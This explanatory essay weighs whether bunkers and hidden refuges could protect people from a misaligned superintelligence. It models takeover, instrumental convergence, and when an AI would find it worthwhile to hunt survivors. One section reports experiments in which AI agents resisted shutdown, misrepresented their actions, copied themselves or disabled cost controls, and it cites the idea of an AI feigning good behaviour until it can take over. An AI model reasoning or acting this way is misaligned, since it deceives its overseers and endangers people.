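# Why bunkers and hidden refuges offer little protection against a misaligned superintelligence

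## What refuges are for, and the threat in question

A refuge, roughly as Beckstead (2015) uses the word in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is a place built to have an unusually good chance of surviving a global catastrophe and to help humanity recover afterwards. The idea descends from the fallout shelters of the Cold War, but those were meant to save the people inside, whereas a refuge protects a small group mainly so that the species, or at least its civilisation, survives. Beckstead grants that refuges look like an expensive way to save lives. They could still look like a cheap way to allow future generations to exist, which is why people who give great weight to those generations have taken an interest in them.

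Refuge designers usually plan for fallout, famine and disease. Beckstead thought refuges would do little against an artificial intelligence that is far more capable than people and has goals hostile to their survival.

### Kinds of refuge

Most existing refuges are refuges by accident. Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, enough for its whole population (7.6 million in the count Beckstead cites) with about a million places to spare. During the Cold War the United States spent billions of dollars on bunkers such as Cheyenne Mountain and Raven Rock to keep the government running after a nuclear strike. Private firms also sell shelters. Radius Engineering had built 1,100 by 2010, and a competitor, Vivos, had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by late 2012. Nuclear submarines can also serve as refuges, since each carries a crew of more than a hundred and can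 stay under water for months. Beckstead also points to the hundred or more "largely uncontacted" peoples, who live far from everyone else, already manage without modern technology, and would be unlikely to all be killed at once by most catastrophes.

None of these makes an ideal refuge. The builders of Mount Weather, a government bunker in the United States, first planned it as an all-male facility, which could not restart a population, and few shelters hold more than about a year of food. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) says a refuge should be isolated and self-sufficient, and treats "surface-independence", the ability to keep going without the Earth's surface, as the gold standard. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) proposes military nuclear submarines or vessels derived from them, on the grounds that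 they already meet this standard and can withstand close nuclear explosions. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a case study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who count China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. This extends the term well beyond places that someone has prepared, though it makes sense for a virus, which needs a carrier to get in.

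Three proposals for purpose-built refuges come up often. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, imagines secret rooms deep in a mine and assumes for the sake of analysis that humanity needs about a hundred survivors living close together. He would fill the rooms with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since a hundred people cannot run an industrial society. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, took up Hanson's suggestion and said he knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge against a range of extinction events (quoted in Beckstead). Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, gives the most detailed sketch: an underground site for about 150 people of fertile age, with a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms and provisions for a few decades. Each group of residents would stay for about a year and then hand over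 to the next, so that the site would always be occupied when a disaster struck.

Hanson and Jebari both want refuges to be secret. Hanson worries that desperate people will loot the stores during a social collapse. Jebari worries about hostile or infected intruders, and would make the location a state secret. This level of secrecy is meant to keep out people like these, and it may or may not work against anything more capable.

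### What a misaligned superintelligence would be

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of such systems, includes economic, scientific and military ability in its definition. As a lower bound, it describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In one week, they would do roughly two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concedes that experiments and construction would not speed up by the same factor, so the scientists would spend much of their time waiting for results.

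"Misaligned" means that the AI pursues goals that conflict with human survival or human control, even if it doesn't hate anyone. Developers train a modern AI's large network until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals line by line. MIRI argues that this process tends to instil some proxy for what the developers wanted. It compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction and left us with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste led people to good nutrition until they invented junk food. Similarly, an AI's proxy could match its developers' wishes during training but conflict with them once the AI has far more power.

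People disagree about how likely any of this is. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% if governments do not act. Jan Leike, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, gave a range of 10% to 90%, which is close to saying he does not know. For refuges, the question is whether a hidden group of people would be any safer if such an AI did exist and was misaligned.

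To answer it, we have to distinguish takeover from extinction. In a full takeover, an AI controls the world uncontested, and neither humans nor a rival AI can reverse this. In a partial takeover, the AI holds some territory, systems or weapons, but others can still resist. Extinction means that everybody is dead. MIRI's argument largely treats takeover and extinction as one outcome, because MIRI expects an AI in control to kill people, either on purpose or as a side effect. That is a separate claim and could be false. An AI might disarm humanity and then ignore it, or keep some people alive for reasons of its own.

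Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent takeover that spared every human life could qualify under the second half of this definition. By contrast, Bostrom counts a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

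A refuge can fail even if nobody inside it is harmed. If an AI takes full control and lets people live, nobody needs the refuge to survive, and its residents cannot rebuild an independent civilisation when they come out. Human totalitarian regimes pose the same problem, and Beckstead left them out of his analysis partly because refuges would have limited use against them.

### A bet on three conditions

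Beckstead treats the decision to build a refuge as a bet, and the bet pays only if three things are all true:

- a global catastrophe occurs;
- the people in the refuge survive it;
- they can then help civilisation recover in a way that people outside could not manage without them.

Enthusiasts tend to skip the last condition. Everyone in a bunker could emerge healthy and still make no difference, because millions of others also survived and have far more food, tools and skill between them.

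Because all three conditions must hold, their chances multiply, so believing that AI is the greatest danger is not in itself a reason to build a refuge. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, that people in a refuge have a one in a thousand chance of surviving it, and that survivors are certain to be useful. The refuge then has a 0.09% chance of serving its purpose. If an engineered pandemic has only a 3% chance of happening, but the refuge survives it half the time and proves decisive in a tenth of those cases, the chance is higher, at 0.15%.

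Beckstead goes through a list of proposed catastrophes and asks which could meet the conditions on survival and recovery. Many fail because they are either what he calls "overkill", which people in refuges would not survive, or "underkill", which would leave so many people and resources intact that nobody would need a refuge. Earthquakes are underkill because the strength of rock limits them to not much more than magnitude 9.6, and one of about that size in Chile in 1960 did not bring the world close to collapse.

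Hanson's chapter contains a small model that shows why the space between the two can be narrow or wide. Let T be the number of people alive before a disaster, S its severity, measured as the number it would kill if the supply of people were unlimited, and D the number it actually kills. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, deaths simply rise with severity until nobody is left:

D = min(S, T)

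(The 2007 manuscript prints "max", evidently a slip.) If people differ a great deal in how well they can resist, because of distance, wealth, health or stockpiles, the curve bends:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

If, again only for illustration, the population is 8 billion and the severity is 80 billion, the first formula kills everyone and the second leaves about 730 million alive. The second formula leaves fewer than a hundred survivors only when the severity is at least about 80 million times the population. Hanson roughly fitted his parameters to the record of deaths in wars. Under the first formula, he got about a one in a thousand chance per year of an event that kills everyone. Under the second, he got a chance of less than one in three million, and a one in 500,000 chance of an event that leaves fewer than a hundred people.

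Beckstead rejects part of this, since he doubts that the statistics of ordinary earthquakes extend to world-ending ones, but the structure is still useful. A refuge makes some people much harder to kill than others, and it can matter only where such differences affect who survives. Where individual resistance varies little, Hanson sees little point in preparing for near-extinction and would put the effort into preventing large disasters. A catastrophe is overkill if being in the bunker hardly changes a person's chances.

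Few cases remain on Beckstead's list after the sorting. Only an engineered pandemic or a cobalt bomb (a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lived radiation) could plausibly leave only the people in a refuge alive after a period of intense destruction, and he doubts both. He is somewhat more hopeful about food crises and social collapse, where a refuge might keep a group isolated and well coordinated. Jebari would object that the worst catastrophe may be one that nobody has thought of, and that a general-purpose barrier is the right answer to it. Beckstead replies that refuges seem to fail against the known catastrophes for general reasons, so they would probably fail against an unknown one too.

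### Two sentences on runaway AI

Beckstead classes runaway AI under overkill and discusses it in two sentences. He groups it with alien invasion as a case of "very powerful hostile forces" and concludes that refuges would be of limited use because such forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". He gives no model or citation here.

The other members of the overkill class do not resemble it much. A physics accident that converted the planet into exotic matter would destroy a bunker because it would destroy everything, and no further question arises. An AI that *could* destroy a bunker might still not do it. "Little trouble" is a statement about ability, and Beckstead covers the rest with the word "hostile". Spelled out, the argument contains at least four separate claims, and any of them could turn out to be wrong:

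- **Motive.** The AI wants the survivors dead, or wants something that requires it.
- **Detection.** It can find people who are trying to stay hidden.
- **Reach.** Once it has found them, it can get at them and kill them.
- **Endurance.** If it does not find them or cannot get in, it is still there when their stores run out.

To kill people inside their refuge, the AI must have a motive, detect the refuge and be able to reach it. People in a refuge that the AI misses can still die if the refuge cannot sustain them for long enough. Even an AI with no interest in survivors could make the Earth uninhabitable through its own industry.

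Another set of invented figures shows how much each claim matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI wants survivors gone, a 70% chance that it then finds a particular refuge, and a 90% chance that it can kill the people in a refuge it has found. Suppose also that a refuge that escapes this has a 90% chance of running out of supplies while the AI is still hunting. Leaving aside damage to the planet, the residents survive in about 23% of cases. Twenty of those 23 percentage points come from cases in which the AI never wanted to kill anyone, and people outside the refuge survive in those cases too. The refuge itself accounts for about three points. Different inputs would give a different total, but any estimate that gives refuges a high survival rate should be checked for cases in which people outside would also survive.

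No superintelligence exists yet, though MIRI, which is unusually worried, writes that one could arrive within a year or two and probably will within two decades. Nobody has therefore observed whether a misaligned one would search for hidden groups. Research on human extinction has a similar problem. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, notes that every proposed cause involves events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, which makes the whole subject deeply uncertain. The evidence on refuges and AI is therefore indirect. Some of it comes from models like Hanson's, which are only as good as their assumptions, and some from scenario studies, which can show that a course of events is coherent but not that it is likely. The rest comes from real events, such as human searches for hidden sites or long stays in sealed habitats, but none of these involved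 a searcher smarter than the people hiding.

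## How a deliberate adversary differs from a blind hazard

To kill everyone, a catastrophe has to reach people all over the planet, and most disasters can't. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies the ones that could by how they would reach the last survivors.

### Three ways to reach everyone

A *ubiquity risk* is present everywhere people are or could plausibly be. Examples are a gamma-ray burst that strikes the entire planet, or enough poison in the atmosphere. A *vector risk* travels with people, like a deadly virus that incubates long enough to spread everywhere first. A danger that is neither everywhere nor carried by people could reach everyone only through extraordinary bad luck, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set aside as too unlikely. The remaining class is *agency risk*, in which a deliberate actor, whether human,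 machine or alien, tries to reach everyone. This includes an actor who has some other purpose and kills everyone by accident.

Refuges work best against vector risks, which need a carrier to get in, and worst against ubiquity risks, for which the paper suggests settlements on other planets. The only agency risk among the paper's five worked examples is an AI that kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives.

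The paper says one reason agency makes survival harder is that an actor who wants nobody to survive can anticipate how people might try to survive and respond to it. Fallout does not respond, so a family that digs its shelter two metres deeper receives less radiation. An adversary that knows people dig deep can start looking for freshly dug earth.

Even so, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that refuges may raise resilience against agency risk as well as vector risk. They recommend late-stage measures that still work after infrastructure and social order have broken down, such as Jebari's permanently occupied underground site. This conflicts less with their warning than it first appears to, because "agency" describes what an actor is trying to do, regardless of how capable it is. A doomsday cult with a homemade virus is an agency risk, and a hidden bunker might well protect people from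 it. The paper includes no estimate of how well a bunker would protect against a superintelligence, so its claim that refuges "may" help is weak evidence in that case.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even an unprecedented global disaster does not by itself imply that everyone dies. People live far apart and in different circumstances, and some could adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain why none of this would leave survivors. One possible explanation is an adversary that searches for the people who remain, whereas a blind hazard would need extraordinary bad luck to reach them all. This explanation works only if the AI has some reason to search.

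### Twenty refuges and one list

The usual answer to a weak refuge is to build more of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a country builds 20 refuges and each has only a 10% chance of surviving some blind hazard. Nobody would choose to shelter in one. But if they fail independently of each other, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

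1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

With 100 such refuges, the chance would be above 99.99%.

Now suppose that an adversary is hunting for the refuges and that a single clue, such as a contractor's file, reveals all 20 locations. The adversary has a 90% chance of finding the file. If it does, it destroys every refuge; otherwise, it finds none. Each refuge still has a 10% chance of surviving, and on average two of the 20 still survive. But because their fates are now linked, the chance that at least one survives is also 10%. It would still be 10% with a thousand refuges if one clue revealed them all.

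The same arithmetic applies to AI safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case ten techniques protect no better than one.

A single blind hazard can defeat many shelters if they share a weakness. A three-year famine, for example, would outlast the food in nearly every existing shelter. But a blind hazard hits a shared weakness only if it happens to be the right kind of hazard, while an adversary can look for one. An adversary can also learn from each success. A storm that destroys one bunker is no better at destroying the next, but a searcher that has opened one bunker knows what to look for elsewhere, even if no record links the two.

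To restore independence, the refuges would need separate builders, designs and records, so that finding one doesn't help the adversary find the rest. With partial separation, the chance that a refuge survives depends on the number of groups that share nothing with each other, however many refuges each group contains. If the 20 refuges form five groups of four, and the adversary has a separate 90% chance of finding each group's file, at least one refuge survives with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Ten pairs would raise that to 65%, and only 20 fully separate projects would bring it back to 88%.

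Using separate builders may not be enough to prevent shared flaws, judging by an experiment in software. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program and use the majority answer, assuming that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In 1984 the researchers ran the programs on a million random test cases. Individually, 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. When asked which parts of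 the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

Like the programmers in the experiment, bunker builders face a common set of problems. Every site needs air, power and a way to get rid of heat, and engineers who have never met may provide them in the same way. The experiment used random test cases, but an adversary would look for the case on which all the designs fail.

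Administering the 20 separate projects also creates records that link them. Somebody has to pay for the projects, and the payer's accounts will show all of them. An inspector checking that they had no supplier in common would first have to compile a list of the projects, which nobody should have. Independent refuges would probably have to come from groups who do not know about each other, and then no one would know how many there are or whether any of them work.

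### How much refuges change the total risk

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think of humanity as having three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability p that a given danger causes extinction is then

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response fails once prevention has failed, and e is the chance that resilience fails once prevention and response have both failed. Refuges affect e.

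Suppose that a refuge programme lowers e by five percentage points, and let c be 10% and g be 50%, again for illustration. The programme lowers p by a quarter of a percentage point whether e starts high or low. If e falls from 0.90 to 0.85, p falls from 4.5% to 4.25%. If e falls from 0.20 to 0.15, p falls from 1% to 0.75%. The relative reduction in p is about 6% in the first case and 25% in the second, but the refuges do the same amount of good in both.

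The value of refuges relative to the alternatives differs between the two cases. Halving c, the chance that the catastrophe begins, would remove 2.25 percentage points in the first case, nine times as much as the refuges do, but only half a point in the second, twice as much as the refuges do. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which of the three factors they can halve the most times. A factor close to 100% is usually a poor candidate. For instance, little can keep the damage from becoming global once a large asteroid has struck, so they would put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food. If a misaligned superintelligence is overkill in Beckstead's sense, e is close to 100% and the same reasoning favours prevention and response over bunkers. Some case for refuges remains, because they also expect diminishing returns in each layer and recommend funding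 all three if the budget is large enough.

It is easy to underestimate e, because it applies only to dangers that have already beaten the other two layers. Suppose a future AI is equally likely to be weak or strong. The weak one has a 10% chance of getting past prevention and response, and then a 20% chance of killing everyone, including those in the refuges. For the strong one, these chances are 90% and 95%. A planner who averages the 20% and the 95% gets an e of about 58%. But nine out of ten AIs that get past the first two layers are strong, so the correct figure is about 88%. An adversary that has already beaten governments and armies is probably capable, and estimates of how refuges would do against it should start from that assumption.

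The model leaves out interactions between the layers, as its makers acknowledge. Their example is travel restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow research on a treatment but inadvertently help people hold out against a hostile actor. Sienicki and Sienicki worry more about harmful interactions. Safeguards that share infrastructure, institutions or information can fail together, and preventing a disaster may use up resources that survivors would need. If a government kept its refuge records on its networks, an AI that defeated the government's response by taking over those networks would defeat resilience too.

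### Fixed odds against an opponent who learns

All these calculations use fixed probabilities, and analysts of terrorism have argued about whether fixed probabilities make sense against an opponent who thinks. The United States Department of Homeland Security adopted a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. It multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that the attack succeeds and the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, accept the method for earthquakes and machines but reject it for terrorists, who study their options before they choose and may even study the defender's estimates.

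In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking and carries out the third. It skips the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably would not work. Whatever ranking the experts produce, the attacks they rate most likely will not happen.

The method can fail even if the estimates stay secret. Suppose an attacker can carry out only one of two plans: A, which has a 30% chance of success, or B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender's budget can cut that to 100,000 for one of the plans or to 200,000 for both. B is more likely to succeed, so the standard method puts the whole budget into defending against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, then four times in ten it will learn that B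 would fail and switch to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, whereas splitting the budget saves 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were accurate, but they didn't account for what the attacker would know by the time it acted.

Past experience can mislead in the same way. In another invented case, plan A has succeeded 46% of the time and plan B 11%, so the defender guards against A. The attackers know that their elite teams nearly always carried out A and their ordinary teams nearly always carried out B, and that B is about twice as likely to succeed for either kind of team. Guarding against A pushes them towards B, the better plan. For the same reason, records of human searches for hidden sites are a weak guide to an AI's search.

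Ezell, who had defended the standard method, objected that intelligence analysts already account for what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. Anyone estimating a refuge's chances against a superintelligence faces this problem more or less by definition. The 90% chance of finding the contractor's file is one such estimate. It illustrates how a shared clue affects 20 refuges, but nobody could measure it, and it would change if the adversary thought of a search method the builders had missed.

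Brown and Cox advise defenders to hedge against a range of things the attacker might know, and to invest in systems that recover well from any attack. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) find that a planner protecting many sites against chance should concentrate resources where they do the most good, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread them to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites. This advice applies only partly to refuges. A planner protecting cities wants to avoid the worst loss, but a refuge programme succeeds if a single site survives. It can tolerate some weak sites, as long as capturing one does not lead the adversary to a strong one. Terrorists also have limited means, and the attacker in the two-plan example can make only one attack. An AI that could attack every site at once would not have to choose between them, so spreading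 the budget would help the defender much less.

A thinking opponent is less dangerous than an asteroid in one respect, because it can decide not to attack. In the two-plan example, the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans thoroughly, because 28% of the time it finds that neither would work and does nothing. A well-informed AI might likewise decide that finding a hundred people in a mine is not worth the effort, depending on what it would gain from their deaths.

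## Whether an AI would have a reason to remove survivors

An AI would need a reason to search for hidden people, because searching takes resources. The usual argument that it would have one is based on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

### What almost any goal requires

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that cares only about playing chess. It can't play if someone unplugs it, so it will try to prevent that. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, since more time, energy and matter would let it play more chess.

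In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and acquiring intelligence, technology and resources. The thesis doesn't depend on emotion. He notes that people fill out tax returns to avoid trouble, even though nobody has a drive to do it.

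Bostrom then applies the thesis to an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". He adds in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly resources. The point about resources hardly matters for people in a refuge, because a hundred bodies contain a negligible amount of useful matter and no AI would search a mountain range to get it. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), MIRI's president Nate Soares says people would die as a side effect of the AI's construction work, like ants under a skyscraper. That gives the AI no reason to look for people away from its construction sites. Its only reason to hunt for hidden people would be that they threaten it.

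Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put part of the argument on a mathematical footing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their model and criticises it. An agent moves between states, each of which carries some reward, and the power it has in a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts as well as possible, R(s) is the reward for s itself, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over the rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will switch itself off. But if we shuffle those values among the states, staying on is best in at least as many arrangements as shutdown is, because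 shutdown is a single state with no exit.

Thorstad replies that Turner and colleagues' theorem shows at most that agents avoid shutdown, and that they only conjecture the further step to seizing resources from everyone else. He also offers a counterexample in which the shutdown state is replaced with a large closed network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep forever. By the same theorem, most agents would tend to enter this network and never leave. Either this is an easy way to make AIs safe, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. The theorem gives even less support to the claim that an AI would hunt survivors, because people who cannot reach an off switch do not remove any of the AI's options.

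Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to study agents whose desires are selected at random, and finds that rationality biases them towards choices that leave less to chance. This bias might give an AI some reason to remove survivors whose plans it does not know, because sparing them would leave something to chance.

### What survivors could do

Survivors might sabotage power lines and data centres, or rebuild an industry that competes with the AI for land and materials. Sabotage would probably be a nuisance at worst. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so an AI may care little about any particular machine as long as something with its goals carries on. The larger danger to the AI, which MIRI names, is that humans could build a second superintelligence with different goals. It might match the first one and take a large share of what the first one wanted.

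A hundred people in a mine would be a long way from building another superintelligence. They would need electricity, chip factories and enough workers to run both, and Hanson assumed that a group of that size could not run an industrial society. A refuge that had stored working computers and a copy of a trained AI model could skip some of these steps.

Refuge designers face a problem because the engineers, machine tools and technical library that help survivors restart civilisation also help them build a rival AI. Hanson's hunter-gatherers would pose much less of a threat to an AI, but they would also take far longer to rebuild anything. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a bare group has a 2% chance of restarting an industrial civilisation if the AI leaves it alone, and a 10% chance of being hunted down. A well-equipped group has a 40% chance of restarting if left alone, but a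 95% chance of being hunted down. The bare group then succeeds in 1.8% of cases and the equipped group in 2%. The equipment makes recovery twenty times as likely if the AI leaves the group alone, but the greater risk of being hunted down cancels almost all of that advantage.

Even the bare group has an advantage only if the AI can tell that it is bare. An AI that knows only that somebody has sealed a mine must judge by what people usually put in sealed mines. It could check only by finding and entering the mine. The residents also cannot make promises on behalf of their great-grandchildren.

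### When a search is worth its cost

The AI's decision can be written as an inequality. It should search if

p × D > C

where p is the chance that survivors eventually do serious damage if nobody looks for them, D is the size of the damage, and C is the cost of the search. This assumes that a search would remove the whole danger. If it would remove only 90% of it, the left side shrinks by a tenth.

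As an illustration, suppose D and C are measured in years of the AI's total output, which for simplicity stays constant. Suppose also that survivors have a one in a million chance of ever building a rival, that the rival would take half of everything the AI would otherwise have produced, and that a thorough search of the planet would use a thousandth of a year's output, or about nine hours' worth.

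If the AI cares only about the next hundred years, D is 50 years of output and p × D is about 26 minutes of output, so spending nine hours of effort on the search would be a waste. If it cares about the next billion years, D is 500 million years of output and p × D is 500 years, half a million times the effort of the search. p × D equals that effort when the AI cares about the next 2,000 years.

The future at stake could be much larger than this. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, puts the computation that a civilisation might perform by colonising space at 10^85 operations or more. A one in a billion billion chance of losing half of that is an expected loss of 5 × 10^66 operations, more than any search of a single planet could plausibly use. The loss from searching does not grow in proportion to the length of the future.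 If the search delays the AI's other projects by nine hours, the AI loses roughly nine hours of output.

The argument's weak point is that it multiplies a very small probability by very large stakes. Nobody knows how to estimate a chance of one in a billion billion, and an agent that rounded such chances down to zero would leave the mine alone. Thorstad notes that many arguments about instrumental goals treat AIs as maximisers of expected utility, which may not describe them accurately. The inequality applies only to an AI that takes very small chances seriously when the stakes are very large.

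### Waiting, watching and confining

*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, an essay that urges people to prepare, argues that the only real threat to a sufficiently advanced AI is another AI. It says humans are a threat only for the first few seconds, until the AI has copied itself across the internet and stopped every rival project. After that, humans can do nothing to the AI, and the essay expects it to ignore them, as a god "will not bother with killing ants". A commenter replied that humans kill a lot of ants, and argued that being harmless would not be enough to protect survivors. They would have to be valuable to the AI, or killing them would have to take more resources than they divert from its goals.

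The essay is probably right that scattered survivors would threaten nobody for decades. But the AI can put off searching for them until they start to recover, and by then it may have better tools. The disadvantage of waiting is that people multiply and spread out. A hundred people whose numbers grow by 2% a year become about 720 in a century and 5,200 in two, and they may no longer all be in one mine.

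While it waits, the AI could watch for the large amounts of electricity and hardware that a rival superintelligence needs, and act only if they appeared. It would not need to know where anybody was. If this caught 999 out of every 1,000 attempts to build a rival, p in the worked case would fall from one in a million to one in a billion, and the break-even horizon would rise from 2,000 years to 2 million. An AI that cared about the next 100,000 years would then leave the refuge alone. One that cared about the next billion would still search, because it would otherwise lose half a year's output on average to the remaining risk, 500 times what the search would use. The resources needed for watching make little difference to this choice, because an AI that had searched and killed would probably keep watching anyway, since it could not be sure it had found everyone.

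Confinement is less help to people in hiding, because the AI has to find them before it can lock them up. Guarding them then takes a small amount of resources every year and leaves some risk of escape. But killing people is irreversible. Thorstad reports an argument of Gallow's that disempowering humans might close off options for an AI by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with, and this seems at least as true of killing them. An AI that was unsure whether people might prove useful could therefore keep some alive, as could one that cared about them slightly. Gallow's other finding, the bias towards leaving less to chance, is a reason to kill them. Which consideration is stronger depends on the AI's goals.

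The case for refuges fails even if the AI watches or confines the residents instead of killing them, because an AI that stops them as soon as they build a power station is still in full control.

### Limited aims and short horizons

Even an AI with a modest goal might have a reason to remove survivors. Bostrom considers an AI whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it uses spare resources to count them repeatedly. Each check does less good than the one before, but the AI keeps going as long as nothing else would raise its chance of success more. By the same reasoning, it might search for and remove anyone who could one day interfere with the paperclips. This holds only if searching uses up nothing the AI cares about. An AI that stopped when its work was good enough, or disliked using resources, would have no reason to continue.

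The AI might also care little about the distant future. If it discounts the future at a constant yearly rate r, endless steady output is worth about 1/r years of output today. At a rate of 1%, that is a hundred years, and the AI in the worked case would not search for survivors even if the damage came at once. It would search only if r were below 0.05%.

Bostrom answers a similar objection about resources by arguing that an AI that discounts the future would still keep sending out probes to gather more of them, because discounting reduces the weight of a distant launch's effort as much as its benefit. Searching for survivors today is different, since the AI would spend effort now to guard against a rival that may be centuries away. But it could postpone the search until the rival was close to emerging, when the effort and the benefit would come at about the same time. Discounting would therefore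 give the residents time, perhaps several generations, but would keep them safe only if the AI had become unable to find them by then.

Thorstad's own objection is about how far an agent will go to gain power. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks the known failures of training, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests, are far too mild to support the third claim. He adds that language models already understand moral instructions well. MIRI answers that an AI can pass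 an ethics test without having the values it describes.

Much of this dispute is about whether an AI would take over the world, which comes before the question of whether refuges would help. Thorstad's doubts mainly lower the estimated chance of a takeover, because an AI that has taken over has already shown that it will go very far. The doubts still have some bearing on whether it would then kill survivors. Most bank robbers do not kill the witnesses, and an AI could likewise seize control and still give some weight to not killing people.

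### Evidence from current systems

Researchers have begun to test whether today's AI systems protect themselves or seek power. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents, placed in deliberately adversarial situations, resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing or tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this behavior to the pursuit of a goal by systems that have tools and some awareness of their circumstances, rather than to a survival instinct. This is roughly what Omohundro predicted.

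Models show much less of this behavior under more ordinary conditions. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, a model could keep a training run going by disabling the cost controls that were about to end it. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those. The paper also cites follow-up work that attributes much of the shutdown resistance in earlier studies to ambiguous instructions.

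Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. An agent that weighed p × D against C should respond to higher stakes as well as to necessity, so these models do not yet look much like such an agent. However, they may simply have given little weight to the word "critical".

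Training can also strengthen or weaken this tendency. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) put the same 76 prompts to successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, as its training progressed. They counted answers that contained reasoning about actions such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share was 25% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 38% after the second, which trained the model on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46% early in the reinforcement learning that followed and ended at 12%. At the peak, the two AI judges that scored the answers agreed only 55% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain. Alparslan and colleagues caution that a positive score does not show that the model has a corresponding internal goal or would behave the same way in another context.

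MIRI would not find the low rates reassuring. It argues that an AI with no real chance of taking over is in a fundamentally different position from one that has a chance, and that "lay low and act nice" is an obvious strategy until the chance comes. This may be true, but an AI with no wish to take over would behave in the same way, so we cannot tell from the low rates which kind we have. A lasting motive to remove survivors would require an AI to keep one goal for decades or centuries, see people without computers as future rivals, and be willing to kill them for that reason. The tasks in *Instrumental Choices* are short, and they show that some current models occasionally break a rule to finish a job.

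## How hidden people could be found

An AI that wanted to kill survivors would still have to find them. The builders of a refuge leave records, often years before any catastrophe, and the people inside need air, power and cooling for as long as they stay, which leaves detectable traces. The AI could use the records or the traces to locate the refuge, and could search the whole planet if neither was enough.

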